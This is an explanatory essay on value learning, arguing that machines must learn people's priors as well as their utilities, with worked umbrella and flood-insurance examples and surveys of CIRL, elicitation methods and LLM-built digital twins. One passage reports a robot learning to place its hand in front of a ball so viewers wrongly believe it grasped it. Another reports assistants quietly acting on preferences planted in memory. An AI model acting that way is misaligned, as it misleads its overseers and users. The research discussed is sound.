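# Learning people's priors as well as their utility functions: open problems for value learning

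## What a machine needs to know about the people it serves

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can learn what people want, instead of relying on a programmer to write it down. Most work in the field represents a person's wants by a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and tries to infer that function from what the person does. But people act on their beliefs as well as their wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes decision theory as much as a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may have expected rain. A machine acting for her may have to learn which, and how it could do so is an open problem.

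### One walk, with or without an umbrella

The umbrella is also the standard teaching example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the following numbers for a person deciding whether to take one on a long walk.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
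| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The top row shows the walker's prior, the probabilities she assigns to the ways the world might be before the observations in question. These probabilities measure her confidence, so another walker in the same town may hold different ones. The numbers in the cells are her utility function. To compare the two acts, she finds the expected utility of each by multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since its utility is 5 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

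The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, makes no difference to the choice. The unit and the zero point are therefore arbitrary, and a 10 on one person's scale has no fixed relation to a 10 on someone else's.

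Suppose the walker looks out of the window first, and that she expects dark clouds on nine rainy days in ten and on three dry days in ten. If she sees clouds, she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior probability by the probability of clouds in that case (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for rain, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for no rain) and rescaling the results to add up to one. Her probability of rain rises from 0.6 to about 0.82. A clear sky would have lowered it to about 0.18. With the utilities in the table, she should leave the umbrella whenever her probability of rain is below one half, so her best plan is to take it if she sees clouds and leave it if the sky is clear. This plan is a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations. Before she looks, its expected utility is 6.1, compared with 5 for always taking the umbrella.

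If the weather can change from hour to hour and she can choose again each time, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of step-by-step choice in which the person cannot see the true state (here the coming weather) and has to infer it from observations (the clouds). To write one down, a modeller lists the states, actions and observations, the utilities, the starting probabilities of the states, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the probability of each observation in each state. A person can have beliefs about all of those probabilities, so learning the walker's outlook means learning more than the figure of 0.6. For example, she may also think that clouds are a poor guide to rain, in which case she will respond to the same sky differently from her neighbour.

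### Inferring wants from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns utility at each step, and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Economists have long done much the same under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

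Nobody behaves perfectly, and a model that demanded perfection would have to reject a utility function after a single lapse. Researchers therefore usually assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled value:

P(a) = exp(α · EU(a)) / Σ exp(α · EU(b)), with the sum taken over all available options b.

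EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, and α sets how reliably the person picks the option with the highest expected utility. In the first umbrella decision, where the expected utilities are 5 and 4, she takes the umbrella about 73 per cent of the time if α is 1, 95 per cent if α is 3, and 50 per cent if α is 0.

Two different explanations of a person's choices fit this formula equally well. In one, she makes mistakes. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust derive, she always picks what is best for her, but her reward includes passing tastes that the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look random in exactly the way the formula describes. A machine built to help her would need to know which explanation is true, since it should correct her mistakes but respect her tastes.

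Expected utility depends on a person's beliefs as well as their utilities. To infer the utilities from the person's choices, an observer must therefore supply probabilities, and if it uses its own, it assumes that the person sees the world as it does. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) criticizes existing methods on this ground, since they usually make strong assumptions about what the person can observe.

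### A shared goal that only one side knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising *her* reward. The second, more fundamental fault is that the method assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching, whereas someone who wants a robot to learn will explain things, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try.

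Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward function has an unknown part, written θ. A draw from a probability distribution sets θ and the initial state of the world, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state and act. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

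A person teaching a robot what she wants may do best to act differently from how she would act alone. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples, and a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and the robot watches and then makes either ninety items of one kind or fifty of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and alone she would make two of them, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that she strongly prefers staples and make ninety, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was making the best choice for someone working alone would expect one of each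 only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The game leaves out any difference of opinion about the world. Both players see the true state, use the same probabilities for what happens next, and know the distribution from which θ was drawn, so only θ is left to learn. That distribution gives the robot its starting uncertainty about the human, which is separate from her own prior about the weather.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions of the model more readily than this one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement that the human be rational and exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve the game, but its method relies on the human having full information. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still gives both players the same known starting distribution, citing convention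 in the literature. The gap also appears outside cooperative games. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents from recorded behaviour, takes estimated beliefs as an input. It lists inferring each agent's internal beliefs together with its rewards as future work.

### Where the question comes from

The demand that a machine learn people's priors as well as their utility functions appears in work on machines that serve several parties. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, now usually called principals, who might build one machine to act for both. They could be individuals, companies or states. The paper models each principal's outlook as a separate POMDP, with that principal's own utilities and its own probabilities for how the world changes and what the machine will observe. It then derives the form a policy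 must take to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could improve it for one principal without making it worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs.

Critch ended with six limitations, in what he took to be increasing order of difficulty:

1. Each party has a fallback if the talks fail, and a Pareto optimal policy may leave one of them worse off than that.
2. The result does not let negotiators aim at an exact pair of expected utilities.
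3. One party may hold information for which the other would give up some control of the machine.
4. The machine has to learn the parties' utility functions, and probably their priors.
5. Whatever method it learns by may give people reasons to misreport.
6. The model draws a clean line between the machine and its environment, which is wrong if others can copy or simulate the machine.

Nearly all of Critch's fourth entry concerns utility functions. They are very hard to specify by hand, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning offers one way to learn them, and any theory of negotiation would have to allow for the teaching this involves. The last sentence is about priors, which "should probably also be learned by a machine in some way", but Critch proposed no method. The corresponding entry in *New paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked,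 has "priors" in its title but discusses only goals.

The remark about priors is brief, although the whole result depends on them. The derivation takes both parties' probabilities as given and assumes that each party knows the other's. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a later version of the work, Critch and Russell (2017) kept that assumption, called it critical, and defined the priors as the principals' beliefs when the machine is created. Someone still has to elicit those probabilities from people.

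### What a learned prior is for

A machine could use a person's prior to interpret her behaviour, to judge options as she would, or to decide how much influence she gets over a machine she shares with other people. These uses are easy to confuse, and the differences between them matter once the machine knows more than she does.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), published two years before Critch's paper, gives a clear example of interpretation. In its simulated town, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. But the town also has a noodle shop, which is closed, and she may not know that. If she firmly believed it was open, the best explanation of her route is that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of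 whether she likes them. The paper's program models a person as a combination of a prior, a utility function, a noise level and habits of discounting the future, and computes how probable each combination is given what she did.

To judge a person's options, a machine needs probabilities as well as her utility function. Suppose a walker asks a machine to pack her bag. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6, but the machine has seen the radar and puts it at 0.1. Using her estimate, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. Using the machine's, packing it still has an expected utility of 5, but leaving it has 9. Her utility function is the same in both calculations, so the machine must decide whose forecast to use.

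When a machine serves two people, their priors also affect how much influence each has over it. Critch's theorem implies that a Pareto optimal machine must, over time, give more weight to the wishes of the person whose prior better predicted its observations.

A machine needs a person's prior to interpret her choices even when its own beliefs are more accurate than hers. It arguably needs her prior more in that case, because the further apart their beliefs are, the more it will misread her choices by assuming she shares its own. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it had grasped it. If the machine knows where its hand was and assumes the viewers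 knew too, it will learn that people like hands held in front of balls. Lang and Forré propose to credit the approval to what the viewer believed had happened, so that the machine learns that people like grasping. This requires a model of the viewer's false belief, however well informed the machine is.

The case for judging options by her prior is much weaker, at least when the facts are plain. Robotics researchers already build systems that infer a person's false belief in order *not* to act on it. In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), the system infers that a man is reaching for the wrong box and that a helper should hand him another. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) keeps its own map of a room separate from its estimate of the person's, and tells her about misplaced objects that matter to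 her task. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until it interferes with what the person is doing. All of these systems deal with household objects, where it is easy to check who is right and presumably nobody would prefer to stay mistaken. They give little guidance for a dispute in which the person cannot check the machine's claim to know better.

Influence over a shared machine is the exception, because the principals' priors can still matter even when the machine knows more than they do. The principals agree on terms before the machine acts, and each accepts or refuses based on their own beliefs. Two people who disagree about the future can both welcome an arrangement that gives more weight to whoever turns out to be right, even if a third party already knows who that will be. Critch and Russell add in a footnote that the disagreement must be persistent and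 one the machine cannot mediate. If the machine could show both principals its evidence beforehand and bring them to the same probabilities, neither prior would predict better than the other, and the weights would stay as agreed.

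## Why utility functions and priors are hard to write down

Critch called it "notoriously difficult" to specify a utility function for a machine, but did not explain why. One reason is the number of possible outcomes. The umbrella table has four outcomes because it describes the world by two yes-or-no features, whether it rains and whether the walker has her umbrella. Each additional feature doubles the number. Thirty features, too few to describe the contents of a kitchen, give 2³⁰ outcomes, or about 1.07 billion.

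A complete utility function over 1,073,741,824 outcomes gives each one a number. A complete prior gives each one a probability, which takes one fewer number because the probabilities add up to one. Someone who stated one number a second without stopping would need 34 years for either list. Both lists describe a single moment. Critch's utility functions rank whole sequences of states, so that they can capture a concern for the order in which things happen. Two consecutive moments already allow about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences.

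### What independence assumptions leave out

The usual way to shorten these lists from a billion numbers to thirty is to assume that features do not interact. For a utility function, each feature gets a weight, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the features it has. For a prior, each feature gets a probability, and the probability of a combination is the product.

Both assumptions fail in ordinary cases. Suppose the walker is packing for a wet day. She gives a utility of 0 to going without protection, 5 to taking only an umbrella, 5 to taking only a raincoat and 4 to taking both, since the second item keeps her no drier and adds to her load. Adding the weights gives 10 for taking both, so the machine packs both, which she likes less than either alone. Different weights would not help, because if each item has a positive weight, the sum always ranks taking both above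 taking either alone.

For beliefs, suppose someone in a mountain village thinks that each of the two roads out has a one-in-ten chance of being closed tomorrow. If the closures are independent, the chance that she is cut off is one in a hundred. But if she thinks that only snow closes the roads, and that it always closes both, the chance is one in ten. A machine that assumed independence when deciding whether to stock up on food would then underestimate the danger tenfold, by her own reckoning.

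A modeller can add some interactions back. A utility function with a weight for every feature and every pair of features needs 465 numbers. A prior in which each feature depends directly on at most three others needs at most 240. Both are manageable, but the modeller has to decide beforehand which interactions to include, and no one can tell from the finished list of numbers whether an interaction is missing.

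Cleverer questions cannot remove the need for such assumptions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied utility functions, assuming only that more of a good thing is never worse. They proved that even with just two people, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of features. They therefore used a weighted sum instead.

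### Preferences that shift and probabilities that do not cohere

Even a short list is useful only if people can fill it in. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was the choice of 72 per cent. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

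No utility function over the number of survivors can prefer the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have changed their choice if they had seen the other version. A machine would conclude that people avoid risk if it asked about lives saved, but that they seek risk if it asked about deaths. Neither wording is neutral, so the machine's designers cannot simply pick the correct question.

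Stated probabilities have a similar fault. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), people read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable, but 85 per cent said it was.

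Suppose someone gives Linda a 10 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 30 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. A machine cannot copy both answers into a prior, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. It could lower the second figure to 10, raise the first to 30, or choose values in between. Each of these changes would make the person's beliefs coherent, but the resulting beliefs would differ, and the original answers give no reason to prefer one change over another.

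How often people really make this mistake is disputed. Some readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, in which case their answer is sensible. *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, an online review of the dispute, reproduces a reply based on another version of the experiment, in which 86 people ranked five statements and each saw only one of the two about bank tellers. The feminist bank teller was still ranked as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4. However, *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people broke the rule when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and that the proportion fell dramatically when they could consult one or two others. Incentives and discussion may therefore lead people to give a machine more coherent probabilities, though paying people for honest ones has its own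 difficulties. A belief that someone reaches through discussion may also differ from the one she was acting on before.

People cannot answer some questions about what they want. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. It affects where she can safely walk, but she cannot say what depth she wants. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation instead of answering. Every participant did so at least once. People then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples, and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures do not show that the preferences were stable or that another explanation would have produced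 the same ones.

The model of shoppers in the same paper avoids that last problem by assuming that each simulated shopper has a target item from the start. She only learns from the conversation which of the item's features she wants. If people partly make up their preferences during a conversation, the machine's choice of examples will influence what they come to want, and there may have been no earlier utility function for it to learn.

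### Standard gambles and expert interviews

Decision theorists use the standard gamble to turn settled preferences into numbers. The interviewer gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the person chooses between having it for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent between the two. The expected utility of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of the outcome is also p. In the umbrella example, the best outcome is to be dry and free and the worst is to be wet. If the walker is indifferent at p = 0.5, being dry but encumbered has a utility of 0.5, which matches the table's 5 on a scale of 0 to 10.

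The procedure values one outcome at a time, so it could never cover a billion outcomes. If the features do not interact, it needs only one gamble per feature. The person compares an outcome in which only that feature is good with a gamble between everything good and everything bad. The feature's weight is the probability of everything being good at which she is indifferent between the two. The weights should add up to one, and any other total means that the features interact or that the answers are unreliable.

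But thirty weights that add up to one average about 0.03. The person has to judge whether she would be indifferent at a 3 per cent chance or a 4 per cent chance, and the difference changes the weight by a third. She also has to choose thirty times between a certain outcome and a gamble, and the wording of the disease problem reversed choices of this kind.

Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 volunteers from academic communities to compare possible results of the United States heart transplant system, rather than gambles. The results differed on six objectives, including years of life gained and the share of waiting patients who survive a year. An algorithm chose each pair of results based on the previous answers. Participants needed about 40 comparisons on average to settle the six weights. Each participant then answered ten new questions, and the weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers.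 Most of the misses were near ties, since accuracy rose to 91.2 per cent when the researchers allowed a margin of error of 0.1.

This is a good result for six objectives. If the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is roughly the best that the paper's theory allows, thirty objectives would take 200 comparisons. People who abandoned the survey stopped after about eight comparisons. Because nobody faced a gamble, the attitude to risk attributed to the participants comes entirely from the assumption that utility is a weighted sum.

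For probabilities, statisticians use expert elicitation, a structured interview that turns a specialist's knowledge into a prior for a statistical model. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) lists the people involved: an expert, a facilitator, a modeller who will use the prior, and a statistician who trains the expert in probability and gives feedback. The expert supplies a few summaries, and the statistician fits a distribution to them. An engineer might say that a pump has an even chance of lasting ten years, a one-in-four chance of failing before seven, and a one-in-four chance of lasting beyond fourteen. Several curves fit these numbers closely. A normal curve gives the pump a one-in-twenty chance of lasting beyond about 19 years, while a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail, puts the same chance on about 23. Unless someone asks the expert about such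 extremes, the statistician's choice of curve determines their probabilities.

The form of the question matters here too. The same paper cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people built a whole distribution on a graphical display. The averages and ranges calculated from these distributions were more accurate than the ones people gave when asked for them directly.

These interviews are slow. In a well-known protocol called SHELF, experts train, give individual judgements, discuss them and reach a consensus before anyone fits a distribution. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) calls the process costly and time-consuming. The process produces a distribution for a handful of quantities, but thirty features have 435 pairs that might depend on each other, as well as larger groups.

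SHELF also has a different purpose from learning one person's prior. It uses training and discussion to improve the experts' beliefs, which suits a hospital that wants the best available estimate of a drug's effect. But a machine trying to work out why someone took a longer route to a café needs the belief she had when she set off, including any mistakes in it.

### The person's concepts and the machine's variables

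Both kinds of interview begin with a list of outcomes or quantities that somebody has to write. A person's utility function and prior are about things as she conceives them. The machine's variables may divide up the world differently, in which case even a sincere and precise answer needs translating.

The walker's probability of 0.6 for rain is a simple example of the difficulty. Her machine may record rain as millimetres of water per hour at a weather station two miles away. To store her probability, it needs a definition of rain that specifies how much water must fall, for how long and where. She has probably never decided this herself. If drizzle does not bother her, a machine that counts any measurable water as rain will assign both her 0.6 probability and her utility for getting wet to the wrong event.

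The transplant study has the same difficulty. Participants weighed the transplant rate of "socio-economically disadvantaged" patients, whom the researchers defined as those living in communities that score at least 80 on an index of distress. This definition excludes poor patients in prosperous communities and includes well-off patients in distressed ones, so a participant who cares about poor patients may have given weight to a variable that only partly matches her concern. Zilberstein and colleagues point to a related mistake in earlier surveys. They argue that asking people which of two patients should come first made them judge the means of allocation, when the aim was to learn what ends they wanted it to serve.

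Harder cases arise when a person's concept depends on a false theory. In the nineteenth century, many people believed that foul air carried cholera. A householder of the time might have wanted the bad air driven out of her cellar and put a high probability on falling ill if it stayed. A machine with modern medical knowledge has no variable for air that carries cholera. It could translate her wish as getting rid of the smell, which is what she would check for, or as getting clean water, which would help protect her from cholera. The choice depends on what she would want if she knew more, and that information is not in the utility function or prior she would have stated.

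Critch's model allows such differences. Each principal's POMDP has its own set of states, and the principals need to share only the machine's actions, its observations and the number of steps. So two principals can describe the world in different terms and still instruct one machine. But the model takes both sets of states as given. A machine that had to learn a principal's outlook would first have to discover which states she distinguishes and how she thinks they affect its observations. Only then could it assign probabilities and utilities to them.

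### Values and beliefs in plain words

Language models are a real advance on the problem of concepts. A person can now say what she wants and expects in her own words, without a list of variables, and a model can usually interpret a word like "rain" as she means it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had models interview people with free-form questions and found that this was "(sometimes)" more accurate and took less effort than older methods. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray (2026) combine such a conversation with a Bayesian rule for choosing the next question. In a test of investment advice with simulated clients, their system made better recommendations after a few exchanges than a language model alone.

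Plain words don't specify the numbers, however, so the model has to supply them. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a language model reads a description of someone's belief about a proportion, such as how often a coin lands heads, and returns a prior. In one test, the description centred on one half and ended "I am quite confident in this belief." The model returned a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which puts about 90 per cent of the probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After eight heads in ten tosses, the most probable value moves to 0.67. But "quite confident" could as easily mean Beta(50, 50), which puts 90 per cent between about 0.42 and 0.58. The same tosses would then move the most probable value only to 0.53. The paper treats the model's reading as correct, even though the strength of the belief came from the model rather than the description.

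Language models are often overconfident when they draw on their own knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) had several models propose priors and reflect on them. Many of the moderately informative priors were too confident and agreed poorly with the data. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which had models estimate population statistics, found that extra reasoning did not always help. A machine that fills the gaps in a person's prior this way may attribute firm opinions to her on matters she has never thought about.

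Utilities derived from language models can be inconsistent too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a traveller or tenant wanted. They asked for the most that person would pay for each item, and separately for the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, the first should be worth $50 more in a direct comparison. For every model, at least some sets of answers fitted no single utility function. The best fit missed by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotel rooms. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. Giving a language model a description of what someone wants therefore does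 not guarantee a coherent utility function. People are also inconsistent about prices, and the study did not test whether the models are worse.

People's explanations also don't obviously add much information to their choices. Thirteen of the participants in the transplant study wrote down reasons for their answers. Their six weights predicted 82.3 per cent of their later choices, while the best language model result, using their reasons, earlier answers and weights, was 79.2 per cent. With ten questions each, the gap is only four answers in 130, too small to prove that the weights are better. But if the reasons contained a lot that a weighted sum misses, the language models should have predicted more choices correctly than the weights did.

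The most direct evidence on how models fill gaps comes from digital twins, language models that answer new questions as a particular person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twin's answers with the human's on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy as one minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale.

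| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers would have scored 0.629 for accuracy, so most of the twins' success came from the model's general assumptions about people. The 500 answers helped it rank people relative to one another, but on average the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the humans they represented. Peng and colleagues describe the base model as a Bayesian prior that the personal data fails to outweigh. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the correlation.

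Another of their findings, that the twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers where the humans did not, is more worrying for learning people's beliefs. A twin of the person who walked past the closed noodle shop would probably know it was closed, and so would miss the best explanation of her route, which is that she didn't know.

Other researchers have had better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from interviews that matched people's answers to a general social survey 83 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Using demographics alone gave 74 per cent. Peng and colleagues object that, in earlier work of this kind, outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The same interview-based project scored only 66 per cent on economic games, where the right move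 often depends on what a player expects others to do.

Preferences also change, and current models often miss the change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated users. Given a user's full history, GPT-6 Astra answered 28.5 per cent of questions correctly and gave the outdated preference in 29.5 per cent. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 63.5 and 19.5 per cent. Both models did slightly worse with a version of the history less than a twentieth as long in which the change was only implied, so length does not seem to be the main problem.

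A person could correct a wrong guess about her if she saw it, but assistants often store such guesses in memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 questions whose answers depended on the user's own values. With neutral notes in memory, the assistants told the user which option to take, without explaining the trade-off, in at most 3 per cent of answers. They did this most often when the researchers had planted a preference in the notes. Users saw the recommendation but not the note behind it, so they could not tell that the assistant had relied on a preference they might not hold.

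## Why choices do not separate beliefs from values

People find it hard to state their priors and utility functions, but a machine can also watch what they do. Suppose it watches someone with none of the faults described so far. Her probabilities are coherent, her utility function never shifts, and she always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The machine still can't infer from her choices what she believes and what she wants, because different combinations of beliefs and desires lead to exactly the same behaviour. In statistical terms, her prior and utility function are not identifiable, which means that no amount of data on her choices would determine them uniquely.

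### Two readings of one insurance purchase

A woman who lives near a river buys flood insurance. A machine that manages her finances could explain the purchase in two ways.

| | Flood | No flood | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A: her probabilities | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Insure | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Don't insure | −20 | 0 | −2 |
| Reading B: her probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Insure | −0.5 | −1.125 | −1 |
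| Don't insure | −10 | 0 | −2 |

In reading A, she thinks a flood is fairly unlikely but dreads it. In reading B, she thinks it is twice as likely but minds it half as much. In reading B, she also minds paying the premium less in a flood year than in a dry one. That would make sense if, for example, her sister would take her in after a flood, leaving her with less to spend money on.

Her choice depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Being uninsured in a flood contributes 0.1 × −20 = −2 in reading A and 0.2 × −10 = −2 in reading B. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general recipe. Replace her probabilities p with any others, p′, that give every state some chance, and rescale her utilities in each state s to compensate:

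u′(s) = u(s) × p(s) / p′(s)

The new pair gives every option the same expected utility as the old one. Here, factors of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for a flood and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 for no flood turn reading A into reading B.

More data of the same kind won't separate the two readings. The machine could watch her accept or refuse every possible insurance contract and bet on the river, and both readings would fit every answer. Watching her respond to news doesn't help either. Suppose a January forecast of a wet year comes before 80 per cent of flood years and 20 per cent of dry ones, and she knows this. After such a forecast, her probability of a flood is 31 per cent in reading A and 50 per cent in reading B. But going uninsured is still about 6.15 times as bad as insuring in both readings, because the forecast multiplies the same products by the same factors.

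The difference matters once the machine has better information than she does. Suppose it knows the true chance of a flood is 8 per cent. With the utilities in reading A, insuring is worth −1 and not insuring −1.6, so it should buy the insurance. With the utilities in reading B, insuring is worth about −1.08 and not insuring −0.8, so it should not buy it. It should insure her at any risk above 5 per cent if reading A is right, but only above about 10.6 per cent if reading B is right.

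Some decision theorists have considered the question pointless. Tsakas reports their view that beliefs and utilities are only parts of a formula for predicting choices, so any pair that predicts them will do. This is reasonable for someone forecasting insurance sales, but it fails for a machine that has to combine the householder's values with its own forecast, because the two interpretations of the householder's choice then lead to opposite actions.

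### Savage's convention

Reading B is an example of state-dependent utility, where the same prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. Leonard Savage ruled this out in his 1954 theory, the classic derivation of probabilities from choices, and so obtained a unique prior. If paying the premium has to be equally bad in every state, reading B is ruled out, and only a flood probability of 10 per cent fits her choices.

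The rule is a convention that her choices can neither confirm nor refute. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The convention also leaves open which prizes count as the same. Suppose the householder can trade vouchers for a day of a builder's labour. After a flood every builder is busy, so a voucher is worth 2 to her on reading A's scale, compared with 8/9 in a dry year. An observer who applies Savage's rule with money as the fixed yardstick will arrive at reading A and a flood probability of 10 per cent. Another observer might apply the same rule to the same choices but take a day's labour as the yardstick, rescaling the householder's utilities until a voucher is worth 1 in both states. This observer will arrive at reading B and a flood probability of 20 per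 cent.

Savage attributed a version of this puzzle to the simplified "small world" in which an analyst frames a decision. In *State-dependent utilities*, first published in 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) argue that it is just another case of two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant. In *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior*, Rubin (1987) used the weakest axioms he could. They still implied that a rational person acts as if maximising expected utility, but they did not separate the person's prior from their utility function.

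Schervish and colleagues also proved that a different kind of question would separate beliefs from values. They imagine acts in which an experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. For example, an interviewer could ask the householder to imagine a wheel that decides whether the river floods, and to say what chance of an uninsured flood would be as bad as the certainty of paying the premium in a dry year. She should answer 5 per cent if reading A is right and 11.25 per cent if reading B is. But no such wheel exists, so the machine would again be relying on what people say about imaginary gambles.

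### Paying for honest probabilities

If ordinary choices do not reveal her prior, the machine might pay her to report it. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment according to the probability she reports and what then happens. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports a probability r of a flood receives

100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if there is a flood, and 100 × (1 − r²) dollars if there isn't.

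If she believes the chance is 10 per cent, an honest report earns her $91 on average, while reporting either zero or 20 per cent earns her $90. An honest report earns the most whatever she believes, so the rule seems to be incentive compatible, meaning that no one gains by misreporting.

The proof assumes that a dollar is worth as much to her in a flood year as in a dry one. If it is worth g in a flood year and k in a dry one, and she believes the chance of a flood is p, then her best report satisfies

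r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × g / k.

In reading B, the same premium lowers her utility by 0.5 in a flood year and by 1.125 in a dry one, so g/k is about 0.44. She believes the chance of a flood is 20 per cent, but her best report is 10 per cent. In reading A, g and k are equal, and she both believes and reports that the chance is 10 per cent. Her report is the same in both readings, so paying her for an honest answer does not help the machine tell them apart.

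Kadane and Winkler (1988) examined this distortion in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. It arises whenever the person has a stake in the event, as most people who live by a river have in whether it floods, because the event then changes what the payment is worth to her.

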